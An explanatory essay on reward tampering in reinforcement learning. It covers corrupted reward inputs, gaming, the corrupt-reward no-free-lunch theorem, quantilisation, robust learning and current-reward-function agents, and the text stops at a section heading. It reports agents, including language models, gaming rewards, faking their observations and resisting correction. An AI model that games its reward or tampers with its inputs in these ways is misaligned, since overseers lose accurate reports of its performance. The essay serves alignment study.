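# Which formal no-tampering guarantees extend to corrupted reward inputs and observations

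## How a reward is computed and where an agent can interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. A chess program might receive reward for a win, a factory robot for a correctly assembled part. The work is divided between building an agent that is good at collecting reward and building a process that gives reward for the right things.

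A capable agent may get more reward by interfering with the reward process than by doing the task. Theorists have proposed agent designs that remove the incentive to interfere, and some of these designs come with proofs. How much a proof guarantees depends on which part of the reward process the agent can influence.

### States, actions and observations

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones (the Markov property), and the transition function stays the same over time. A reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected sum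 of rewards over an episode (one run of the task).

What counts as the state depends on the agent's task. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it may be the positions of the dirt and the furniture. For an agent that acts in the wider world, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) suggests using the state of the entire universe. The computer that runs the reward function is then one more object in the state, and the agent's actions can affect it like any other.

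In a plain Markov decision process, the agent has access to the whole state, but real agents seldom do. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, that carries some information about the state. One image is often too little to act on, so a good policy may use the entire history of observations and actions. The reward, too, is usually computed from partial information, such as a sensor reading or a log file. When that information is wrong about the state, the reward is likely to be wrong too.

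The textbook model also assumes that the designer has attached the right number to every state. Work on tampering drops this assumption and distinguishes two rewards. The intended reward, which many papers call the true reward, is what the designer would give with full and accurate information. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, and a standard agent maximizes this number.

### The reward process as a chain

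Between the task and the number stands a chain of causes:

task state → information about the state → implemented reward function → reward signal → agent

For a self-driving car that has to reach an address, the task state is the car's location, and the information is its GPS reading. The implemented reward function is a program that compares the reading with the address and sends the result to the learning algorithm as the reward signal. If the agent acts in the same world as the hardware and software that compute the reward, its actions may affect any step of the process. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues model online learning, where the agent learns while it acts. They expect many of their results to carry over to training on previously gathered data, but they leave the details open.

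Reward-function tampering happens at the third link. Let Θₜ be the parameters of the implemented reward function at time t, which may change from step to step, and Θ* the parameters the designer intended. The observed reward at time t is then R(Sₜ; Θₜ), and the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*). The designer relies on certain conditions to make Θₜ eventually match Θ*, for instance that the agent does not alter the source code or interfere with the feedback that trains the function. An agent tampers when its influence makes one of these conditions fail. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player execute arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves, and in principle a player could use it to rewrite the score. Avoiding a correction is also tampering if the designer was relying on that correction. A change that the user makes in the agreed way is not tampering,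 even though it also alters the function. Identifying tampering therefore requires more than a Markov decision process; it also requires specifying which part of the world is the reward function and which influences on it are proper.

Input tampering happens one link earlier, between the state and the information. The reward function is unchanged but receives misleading input. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a bug in the GPS receiver lets the car appear to be at its destination, and the car stops driving. Observations also vary for innocent reasons, such as a robot turning its head and changing what its camera shows. The paper therefore allows an intended range of variation in the relation between state and input, and speaks of tampering only when the agent pushes the relation outside that range. The relation that matters is between the input and the *task-relevant* features of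 the state. If a robot holds a photograph in front of its camera, the camera still accurately shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the full state is the same, but its relation to the dirt on the floor has changed.

The last link is the signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that gets maximum reward by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor. It also describes an agent that hijacks the channel and sets its own reward. The paper's model, the corrupt-reward Markov decision process, relates intended reward to observed reward through a corruption function. It does not distinguish which link produced the mismatch or whether the agent helped cause it. The 2021 paper counts tampering with the program's output as reward-function tampering. The signal still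 deserves separate treatment because the flaw in the shower example existed before the robot arrived, and a proof that the robot has no reason to rewrite its reward program does not fix the sensor.

### Gaming

An agent can also collect unearned reward while every link works as designed, by gaming a flawed reward specification. In the best-known case, which the 2017 paper retells, an agent in a boat-racing game went in circles in a small lagoon, hit the same targets repeatedly and lost every race. The program recorded and rewarded the hits correctly, but the designers had specified a reward for hitting targets when they cared about the race.

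*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments for studying unsafe behaviour, including both gaming and input tampering. Each environment has a visible reward and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that represents what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these environments into text and put language models in them. In the boat race, open models of 7 and 14 billion parameters trained with reinforcement learning learned to game the reward, in the strict sense, by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile. Observed reward settled at about 22 and hidden reward near 0, whereas completing laps would have earned about 50.

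In the tomato-watering environment, the agent is supposed to water plants, but it can also alter its observations so that all the plants appear watered. Without training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 in hidden reward, which is consistent with input tampering. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, one of the four models tested, scored 5.01 on both. Because the prompts did not state the goal or explain how the reward worked, these scores are poor evidence about why a model went where it did, though they are good evidence that the two rewards diverge in this environment.

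Usage varies on whether the tomato example counts as gaming. DeepMind's code repository, *ai safety gridworlds*, lists it under "reward gaming" with the boat race. The 2021 tampering paper calls input tampering "a specific variety of gaming" but elsewhere says that reward tampering excludes gaming. The wider sense, which includes input tampering, has some merit, since a function given a false input still computes exactly what its author wrote. But a designer can repair the boat race by writing a function that rewards laps, while no function of the current image alone can repair the tomato example, because a watered plant and a faked one look the same in the image. The proofs depend on this difference, so the narrower sense of gaming is the useful one, in which the input is accurate, the function is untouched and the wrong thing is rewarded.

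### Causal influence diagrams

Proving that an agent has no reason to tamper requires a definition of "reason". In the tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues call an event an instrumental goal if the agent can cause it and the event in turn raises the observed reward. They find such goals by drawing causal influence diagrams, which consist of nodes and arrows with no cycles. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it maximizes, and round nodes are everything else. A solid arrow means that one quantity may causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

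The later proofs rely on the rule that influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. On the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the agent's first action A₁ changes the state of the world S₂, which affects the reward R₂ one step later. The designer wants the agent to earn its reward this way. If the agent can alter the reward function, there is a second path, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. If it can alter the observation function, with parameters Θᴼ, there is a path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, where O₂ is the observation from which the reward function computes the reward. To rule out tampering, the designer has to change the agent's objective so that the unwanted path disappears.

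*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact version of the rule. Suppose the agent could choose a decision d solely for its effect on X, while everything else went on as under its actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if this choice would change expected reward under every optimal policy. The paper proves that a diagram with one decision *admits* such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward. The path is necessary because X takes the same value whatever the agent decides if no path leads from the decision to X, and the reward is the same whatever X is if no path leads from X to a reward. In either case, the expected reward cannot change. The restriction to one decision is less limiting than it seems, because the choice of a whole policy can count as a single decision.

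To say that a diagram "admits" an incentive means only that the incentive is possible, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish that one is present. The "if" half of the theorem shows that for any diagram with such a path, some set of probabilities makes the incentive real, but the probabilities in a particular case may be different. An arrow from X to Y allows Y to depend on X but does not require it to. For example, if the implemented reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent has nothing to gain from using the path through Θ₂, even though that path is still in the diagram.

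A proof that an agent has no incentive to influence X does not rule out side effects, since the agent may still damage X while pursuing something else. The proof also depends on the diagram's missing arrows being correct, because each missing arrow assumes that one variable cannot directly affect another.

A refinement applies to variables the agent learns from. If every path from X to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for X is to make X more informative about something else.

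### Two kinds of guarantee

A result obtained in this way is an incentive guarantee. It shows that tampering is not a means to the agent's objective, but it does not show how well the agent does the task. Such a guarantee is attractive because it does not weaken as the agent grows more capable. Designers can also isolate or encrypt the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect these defences to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them.

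A performance guarantee is about the intended reward itself. The usual measure is regret. Let G(μ, π) be the total intended reward that policy π can expect to collect in environment μ up to some time. The regret of π is

max over π′ of G(μ, π′) − G(μ, π),

or how much intended reward the agent loses compared with the best policy that knows the environment. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so Everitt and colleagues, in the 2017 paper, take the worst case over a whole class of environments.

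An agent can lack an incentive to tamper without doing its task well, and vice versa. A reward function that gives the maximum reward everywhere removes the motive for tampering, but also any motive for doing the task. An ordinary reward maximizer will do well wherever nothing can corrupt its reward, even though it still has an incentive to tamper.

Most of the apparent conflict in this literature comes from conflating the problem of learning from corrupt rewards with that of removing the incentive to tamper. The 2017 paper shows that if rewards can be corrupt in arbitrary ways, no agent can be sure of learning the true reward. The 2021 paper, which shares several of its authors, presents designs for which tampering is not an instrumental goal. Both results hold. The earlier one concerns an agent that has to infer what is wanted from rewards that may be wrong. Several of the later designs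 start from a given reward function, and the question is whether altering it would serve the agent's objective. An agent with no motive to break its sensor can still learn the wrong lesson from one that was already broken. The later designs also don't help if the reward function was poor to begin with, as the 2021 paper acknowledges.

### Two worlds of rocks and diamonds

The tampering paper tests its ideas on two versions of a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds but no rocks to a goal area. The intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

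In the first version the agent can change the reward function. Two tiles on the board hold the reward parameters, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and the observed reward is

(diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either −1 or +1 and flips when the agent steps on its tile. A third tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, both parameters change to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The designer relies on the agent to pass the user without a detour and to keep off the parameter tiles, but the agent can violate either condition. Tampering can increase the agent's reward. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the intended parameters yield 0 per step, while setting both parameters to +1 yields 2.

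*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes an earlier version of this world. In this version, the reward rule consists of words on the board, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, and the agent changes the rule by pushing the words around. The rule initially rewards diamonds, as intended. The later version is a harder test because its rule starts out wrong, so an agent that only leaves its reward function alone keeps the wrong one.

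In the second version, the reward function is fixed, but the agent can fake its input. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the function rewards it for the number of diamonds in its most recent observation of the goal area. Two special tiles corrupt what the agent sees. Visiting one adds a fake diamond to the image of a visible tile, and visiting the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to the camera lens, which move with the agent. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the highest observed reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

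In this world the agent and the reward function get their observations from the same camera. This partly discourages tampering, because an agent that covers the lens with pictures also loses information it may need for its own decisions. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could cover that one without losing any information itself, and the net incentive to tamper would be stronger.

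## The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards

Suppose an agent knows that some of its rewards may be wrong, but not which ones or in what way. Everitt and colleagues (2017) asked how much intended reward such an agent can still be sure of getting. If the corruption can be arbitrary, the agent cannot be sure of learning what the intended reward is. If the corruption is limited, some agents do well, but an agent built to pursue the intended reward can still fail almost completely.

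### The corrupt-reward model

A corrupt-reward Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions, and an intended reward R*(s) between 0 and 1 in each state. The corruption function C turns this into the reward that the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(R*(s)).

In the example of the house robot and the shower, C_s leaves the reward unchanged in most rooms and turns every reward into 1 in the shower. The corruption function can differ arbitrarily from state to state, but it does not change over time, so a corrupt state gives the same false reward on every visit. This makes corruption harder to deal with than noise, because a robot can average out noise by taking more readings, but every reading in the shower will be 1.

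The agent knows a class M of possible worlds but not which of them it is in. Its policy chooses each action based on the states, actions and observed rewards so far, but not the intended rewards. The worst-case regret of a policy π over t steps, written Reg(M, π, t), is its highest regret in any world in M. As before, G(μ, π) is the expected total intended reward of π in world μ.

### Worlds that look the same

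For example, an agent might be in a world with two states, A and B, and be able to go to either one at every step. It observes a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. These could be the intended rewards, with no corruption. But the agent would see the same thing if the intended rewards were 1 in A and 0 in B and the corruption function inverted both.

Let p be the share of its time that a policy spends in B. In the honest world the policy earns p per step when it could have earned 1, so it loses 1 − p. In the inverted world it earns 1 − p and loses p. At least one of these losses is 1/2 or more. A policy that always stays in the wrong state loses 1 per step, which is the maximum. So every policy has a worst-case loss of at least half the maximum, and tossing a coin at each step achieves exactly half.

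The no-free-lunch theorem, which is Theorem 11 of the paper, extends this to all corrupt-reward worlds. Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class M contains every intended reward function and every corruption function. Then for any policy π and any number of steps t,

Reg(M, π, t) ≥ ½ × max over π̌ of Reg(M, π̌, t).

In words, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy there is.

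The proof pairs each world μ with a twin μ⁻. The twin has intended rewards 1 − R*(s) and the corruption function C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). Even spacing ensures that 1 − r is a possible reward whenever r is. In the twin, the agent observes

C⁻_s(1 − R*(s)) = C_s(R*(s)),

which is exactly what it observes in μ. A policy can respond only to what the agent observes, so it behaves identically in both worlds. At each step the two intended rewards add up to 1, and therefore

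G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t.

Let H be the highest total that any policy can reach in μ, and L the lowest. The policy's regret in μ is H − G(μ, π). In the twin, the best total is t − L, because the policy that does worst in μ does best in μ⁻. The regret there is (t − L) − (t − G(μ, π)), or G(μ, π) − L. The two regrets add up to H − L, so the larger is at least half of H − L. Choosing the world μ with the largest gap H − L completes the proof, since that gap is the greatest regret any policy can have in any world in the class.

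The argument holds for any number of steps, so more experience does not help. The paper's conclusion summarizes the result as showing that no agent can outperform a random one, which is too strong if "random" means choosing actions at random. If nine out of ten actions lead to A, random actions lose 0.9 per step in the worst case, while a policy that alternates between the states loses 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising. If every corruption function is possible, observed reward has no connection with intended reward, and the agent has to take a world in which all its rewards are inverted as seriously as one in which they are all correct. Designers usually know more about the corruption than that. The theorem is best read as a reason to require that any claim to learn from corrupt rewards come with an assumption about the corruption.

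### Few corrupt states

The paper's assumption of *limited reward corruption* has two parts. The designers may guarantee that certain "safe" states are free of corruption, such as those in which a robot is back in the laboratory. At most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. In the shower and boat race examples, the gap between observed and intended reward is about as large as it can be, which violates an alternative assumption Everitt and colleagues considered, that the two are always close.

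A limit of this kind can make a big difference. In the example with A and B, suppose that at most one state is corrupt. The observed rewards (0, 1) then rule out the intended rewards (1, 0), because both states would have to be corrupt. This leaves (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and going to B is optimal in all three cases.

This positive result does not hold in larger worlds. To make the task easier, Theorem 16 in the paper also assumes that the environment is *easy*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, can stay in any state, and has many high-reward states available. Specifically, for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have an intended reward below δ, so at least half of them have an intended reward of 1/2 or more. This excludes cases in which the only good state is one that the agent could never have identified.

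The theorem concerns two Bayesian agents. Each starts with a prior, which assigns some positive probability to every world in the class, and updates it as observations come in. One agent maximizes expected observed reward. The other maximizes expected *intended* reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. If this second agent concludes that a high reward is probably false, it will stay away from it. Yet for any number of risky states and any q from 2 up to that number, there is a class of worlds that meets both assumptions and in which the long-run regret per step of both agents is

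1 − 1/(number of risky states).

In the conference version of the paper, this formula uses the total number of states, but the proof, which appears in the longer version, gives the number of risky states.

A case with ten risky states, whose observed rewards run from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, shows why. Once the agent has explored them all, it learns nothing from further visits. It settles in the state with the highest expected intended reward, say the one showing 1.0. Now suppose the intended rewards of two states are swapped, so that the state showing 1.0 is worth 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 is worth 1.0. Only two states are corrupt and high rewards are as common as before, so this world belongs to the class. The observations are also unchanged, so the agent settles in the same state. It earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1.0, a regret of 0.9. With a thousand risky states,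 the regret is 0.999, although only 0.2% of the states are corrupt.

For the agent that pursues intended reward, the theorem needs a condition on the prior. In at least one world of the class, once the agent has visited every state, one state must have a strictly higher expected intended reward than all the others. The proof needs such a state because it works by making that state corrupt. In any non-trivial class, all priors meet the condition except a set of measure zero, which includes some very uniform priors.

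The theorem is about the worst case, which matters more here than the condition on the prior. An agent that maximizes expected intended reward does, by definition, as well as possible on average over its own prior, so its choice is sensible if swapped worlds are as rare as the prior implies. The worst case matters because corruption and the agent's preferences tend to be related. In both the shower and the boat race, the corrupt state is the one that looks best to the agent. An agent that searches many states for the highest observed reward also tends to find the states where that reward is inflated.

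### What this means for incentive guarantees

An incentive guarantee and the no-free-lunch theorem can both hold for the same agent. In the example with A and B, the agent cannot tamper and so has no incentive to, yet it still risks losing half of what is at stake. The theorem does not show that any agent would tamper, since the agent's goal plays no part in the proof.

Theorem 16 also shows that removing the motive for seeking corrupt reward does not by itself keep an agent away from it. The agent that maximizes intended reward has no use for a false reward, but it ends up in the corrupt state by mistake and behaves outwardly just like the agent that sought the false reward.

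### Quantilisation

An agent that maximizes observed reward may choose a corrupt state. *Quantilisation*, which Everitt and colleagues took from Jessica Taylor, may help by replacing maximizing with a random choice among good options. In the simple version, the agent visits every state, picks one with equal probability from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ, and stays there.

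The regret bound takes a few lines to derive. Write n for the number of states on the list. At most q of them are corrupt and, at worst, worth nothing. Each of the others is worth at least δ. The expected intended reward per step is then at least δ(1 − q/n), and the best possible reward is 1, so the long-run regret per step is at most

1 − δ(1 − q/n).

A high threshold secures a better reward in the honest states but shortens the list, which gives the corrupt states a larger share of it. In an easy environment, n is at least (1 − δ)|S|, where |S| is the number of states. The best threshold is then δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the bound becomes

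1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

| Share of states that may be corrupt | Best threshold δ | Regret per step at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The result for 0.1% is impressive, given that both Bayesian agents can have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions. But the bound deteriorates quickly as the share of states that may be corrupt grows. It stops being useful well before it becomes vacuous, which happens only when every state may be corrupt or, for a fixed threshold, when there may be as many corrupt states as states on the list. In an easy environment the average intended reward over all states is at least 1/2, so an agent that ignores its rewards and picks a state at random has a regret of at most 1/2. The quantilisation bound is worse than that once more than about 8.6% of the states may be corrupt,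 partly because the proof counts no more than δ for each honest state on the list.

Random choice helps because the agent no longer always ends up in the state that looks best. It would bring no benefit if the corrupt states were scattered at random. Many learning algorithms occasionally take a random action, but this doesn't help if most actions lead back to the corrupt state.

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation in a small gridworld with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, averaged about 0.92 in observed reward and at most 0.03 in intended reward. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.77 in intended reward with four goal tiles, but only 0.05 with one. Most tiles in this world were worth 0.1, so high rewards were not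 plentiful and the theorem gave no guarantee. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent's result depends on a single random draw.

In most real tasks, an agent cannot collect reward by standing still. For these cases, the paper has a more general version that samples among policies that draw their reward from different sets of states. Sampling from all high-reward policies would not work, because they might all be different routes to the same corrupt state. The general bound again has the form 1 − δ(1 − q/n), but an agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states can meet only a very low threshold, which makes the bound close to 1. Everitt and colleagues present this version as a theoretical device, not as something to implement.

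### Corruption that stands out

Besides counting corrupt states, one way to escape the no-free-lunch theorem is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while in a different state. Another is to assume that false rewards stand out from the rewards of other states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that the designer can supply a distance between any two states that is at least as large as the difference between their intended rewards. Corrupt states must violate this bound by more than any honest state does.

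The second condition excludes the inverted twin from the class, because nearly every state in that world is corrupt and none of the corrupt states stands out from its neighbours. Smoothness alone would not exclude it, since the inverted rewards vary as smoothly from state to state as the intended ones.

The detection algorithm ranks states by how badly they break the rule and removes the worst first, until the remaining states are consistent with one another. It then gives each removed state the lowest reward that its uncorrupted neighbours allow. Mancuso and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every corrupt state, and that an agent trained on the repaired rewards is optimal if some optimal policy avoids the corrupt states. In two small gridworlds, a standard learner trained on the corrupt rewards averaged 48 in intended reward. With detection, it reached the optimum of 64 but needed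 about twice as many episodes as a learner with clean rewards.

The distance is hard to choose because the designer must know how much the intended reward can vary between any two states, which already requires knowing a good deal about that reward. An error that inflates the rewards of a whole region of similar states by the same amount may also go unnoticed.

### Budgets and coin flips

Most recent work on learning from corrupt rewards uses different models, in which an adversary interferes with an otherwise uncorrupted signal. The guarantees are much stronger than those above, but they depend on additional assumptions.

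Some results assume that the adversary has a budget C, which limits the total change it can make to the rewards during training. Early regret bounds for bandits, which are decision problems with a single state, multiplied this budget by a measure of the problem's difficulty, while later bounds add it, according to the history in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026). For Markov decision processes in which the adversary can corrupt both rewards and transitions, the best known regret over K episodes is of the order of √K plus the two budgets, with a matching lower bound, according to the summary in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026). Additive bounds also exist for strong adversaries. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), the adversary sees the chosen action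 and its clean reward before deciding what to change, so it can save its budget for actions that the learner rarely tries. If the budget is known, regret over T rounds is still about d√T + dC, where d is the number of dimensions.

These bounds give no useful guarantee in the shower example. Each step in the shower changes the reward from 0 to 1 and uses one unit of the corruption budget. A robot that stays there for T steps therefore accumulates a total corruption of T, and a bound of √T + T exceeds the most it could lose. Budget bounds are informative only if total corruption grows more slowly than time, and it does not when a fixed fault affects a state that the agent prefers.

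A bound's guarantee also depends on its benchmark. The same summary mentions a bound that does not include the budget for corrupted rewards, but this bound compares the learner with the best policy for the *corrupted* model. It therefore limits the loss of observed reward, and the robot in the shower loses none.

A small amount of corruption can do serious damage to a learner that takes no precautions. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study an attacker who wants the learner to adopt a particular policy. The attacker leaves the rewards for that policy alone and alters the others. As the learner comes to prefer the target policy, it strays less often, so the attacker alters rewards less often. In some environments, the total corruption needed therefore grows more slowly than time. In others, the attacker needs total corruption proportional to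 time, even against standard algorithms.

Instead of a budget, a second family of results gives the adversary a probability ε at each step, independent of everything so far, of being able to replace the reward with any number. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity, 2025) shows that the adversary can then make temporal-difference learning, a basic method for estimating the long-run reward of a fixed policy, converge to any estimate it chooses. Ordinary methods do badly in this setting because they rely on averages, and even a rare replacement can move an average any distance if the number is large enough.

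Robust statistics remove most of the error caused by false rewards. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, discard extreme rewards before averaging the rest, separately for each state and action. The remaining error in the estimated long-run values is of the order of √ε, however large the false rewards are. If honest rewards contain no noise and ε is below 1/2, taking the median removes even this error, because most of the rewards recorded for any state and action are eventually honest and identical.

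Their proof that the √ε error is otherwise unavoidable resembles the no-free-lunch proof. It constructs two decision processes, each with its own adversary, whose observed rewards have the same distribution. But because the adversary corrupts only a fraction ε of the rewards, the two processes cannot differ much, and confusing them causes little loss. In the corrupt-reward model, by contrast, every reward from a corrupt state is false, so the median of a thousand readings in the shower is still the false value 1.

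Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply a related idea to language models whose answers a program marks right or wrong. They treat the program as a random channel with a false-positive rate p and a false-negative rate n. A wrong answer then earns p on average and a right one 1 − n, so a designer who knows both rates can rescale the reward to make it correct on average. In the inverted world both rates are 1, and the rewards alone cannot distinguish this from both rates being 0, so the designer has to learn the rates from another source. The channel model also does not cover the case where the program always accepts a particular wrong answer.

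### Corrupted observations of the state

All the results for the corrupt-reward model assume that the agent knows which state it is in. The robot knows it is in the shower, even though it may not know whether the reward there is genuine. Everitt and colleagues list hidden states and false signals about the state among their open questions.

The no-free-lunch theorem also holds when the agent's observations of the state are corrupted. The inverted twin differs from the original world only in its intended rewards and corruption function, so the agent makes the same observations of the state in both, accurate or not, and still cannot tell the two worlds apart.

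The positive results do not carry over as easily to corrupted observations. A list of safe states is of little use to an agent that can wrongly believe it is in one of them. A quantilising agent has to return to the state it picked, which it may fail to do if it misidentifies states. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, a real diamond and a picture of one produce the same image, so the agent cannot correctly list the states or count the corrupt ones.

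*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) covers an adversary that can falsify the report of which state came next as well as the reward, each with its own small probability. The algorithm collects data in batches and updates its estimates once per batch. Its error exceeds that of ordinary Q-learning on clean data by only a small term, which for false states is proportional to the probability of corruption.

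Three features of the set-up make this possible. The learner always has an accurate record of the state in which it acted, and only the report of the next state can be false. As Maity and Mitra point out, the adversary chooses the corrupted data but not when corruption occurs. A random coin flip determines the timing, and neither the adversary nor the learner can influence it. The data also come from a fixed policy, so the learner's changing preferences can't lead it towards more corruption. By contrast, when an agent tapes pictures to its own camera lens, its actions determine when its observations are false.

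## Optimizing the current reward function when its inputs can be altered

An agent that can rewrite its reward function has a motive to do so, because a more generous function will give it more reward later. Current-reward-function optimization removes this motive by having the agent evaluate every possible future with its current reward function. The proofs supporting this design only cover changes to the function itself, so an agent that meets all their conditions may still have good reason to falsify the function's inputs.

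### Judging the future by the present function

Let m be the last step of an episode. At time k, a standard agent chooses its action to maximize the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

so each future state counts for whatever the reward function of that moment gives it. A current-reward-function agent maximizes

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

The two formulas differ only in the index on Θ. Under the second, the agent predicts which states a plan will lead to and scores them with its present reward function. A plan to install a function that always gives the maximum reward would get a perfect score under the first formula but a low one under the second, because the agent would stop doing the task once the new function was installed. The agent cannot alter Θₖ, because Θₖ is already set when it chooses its action at time k.

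Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber. His *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function, which plays the same role here as a reward function. A rewrite that abandons the goal therefore fails the test. In 2011, Daniel Dewey described a related design, the observation-utility maximizer, which applies a given utility function to the observations it expects instead of maximizing a number it receives from outside. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, remark that a reinforcement learner resists every attempt to stop it from seizing its reward, and that switching to Dewey's design removes the problem.

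Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the idea into a theorem. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface that has a bug. By typing a certain command instead of a move, the agent can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The paper compares three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores the future by the utility function it will have then. Typing the command is optimal for it.
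- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would stay in charge whatever it did to itself. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts that a modified successor would act differently. It does not type the command, because the successor would have no reason to win at chess.

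The proof for the realistic agent proceeds one time step at a time. Suppose the agent could hand over to a successor that would, after some observation, choose an action that is worse under the original utility function. Because the agent assigns every observation a positive probability, this successor has strictly lower expected utility than the existing policy, so an optimal agent would not choose it. Any successor the agent chooses is therefore as good as the original in every situation that actually arises. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and the designer does not have to penalize self-modification.

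The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it measures performance by the agent's initial utility function and assumes that this function is right. Everitt et al. (2016) concede that this makes the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". The proof also requires perfect optimization. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails for agents of limited rationality. An agent that overlooks small losses may accept a slightly worse successor, which may then accept a successor slightly worse than itself.

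### When the reward function changes

A reward function may change for good reasons, such as a user's correction. A current-reward-function agent then pursues one objective before the change and another after it. In the world of rocks and diamonds, it may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. The 2021 tampering paper calls this time-inconsistency (TI) and describes two designs that handle it differently.

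A *TI-considering* agent takes into account that it will later choose actions to optimize whatever reward function it has by then. In the causal diagram, each time step has its own agent with its own rewards. The first agent has a path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where R₃ is the reward that the *first* function, Θ₁, gives to the state S₃. This agent may therefore want to influence Θ₂ to control its successor's actions. Claim 2 of the paper states that, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal such an agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. The parameters can change as long as any policy that is optimal for the later function is also optimal for the present one.

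A *TI-ignoring* agent chooses each action as if it would control all later actions and never observe a later reward function, even though this is false whenever the function changes. This removes the path through A₂, because the agent plans for A₂ to optimize Θ₁ whatever happens to Θ₂. By Claim 3, which needs only two of the assumptions, this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, either to change it or to protect it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already used the same approach to make agents safe to interrupt.

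The TI-ignoring agent plans in the same way as the ignorant agent of 2016. The earlier paper treated the agent's indifference as a danger, while the later one values it because users may need to correct the reward function. An agent that does not resist corrections still does not guard against accidents, so Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether allowing corrections or guarding against accidents matters more.

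The TI-ignoring agent is simpler to compute. It predicts the states that each policy would lead to, scores them with the current reward function, and takes the first action of the best policy. A TI-considering agent also has to predict its future reward functions, and it has to plan backwards from the last step because its best current action depends on what each later version of itself will do. Earlier analyses suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering, while Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best next action, may be TI-ignoring.

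### The assumptions behind the two claims

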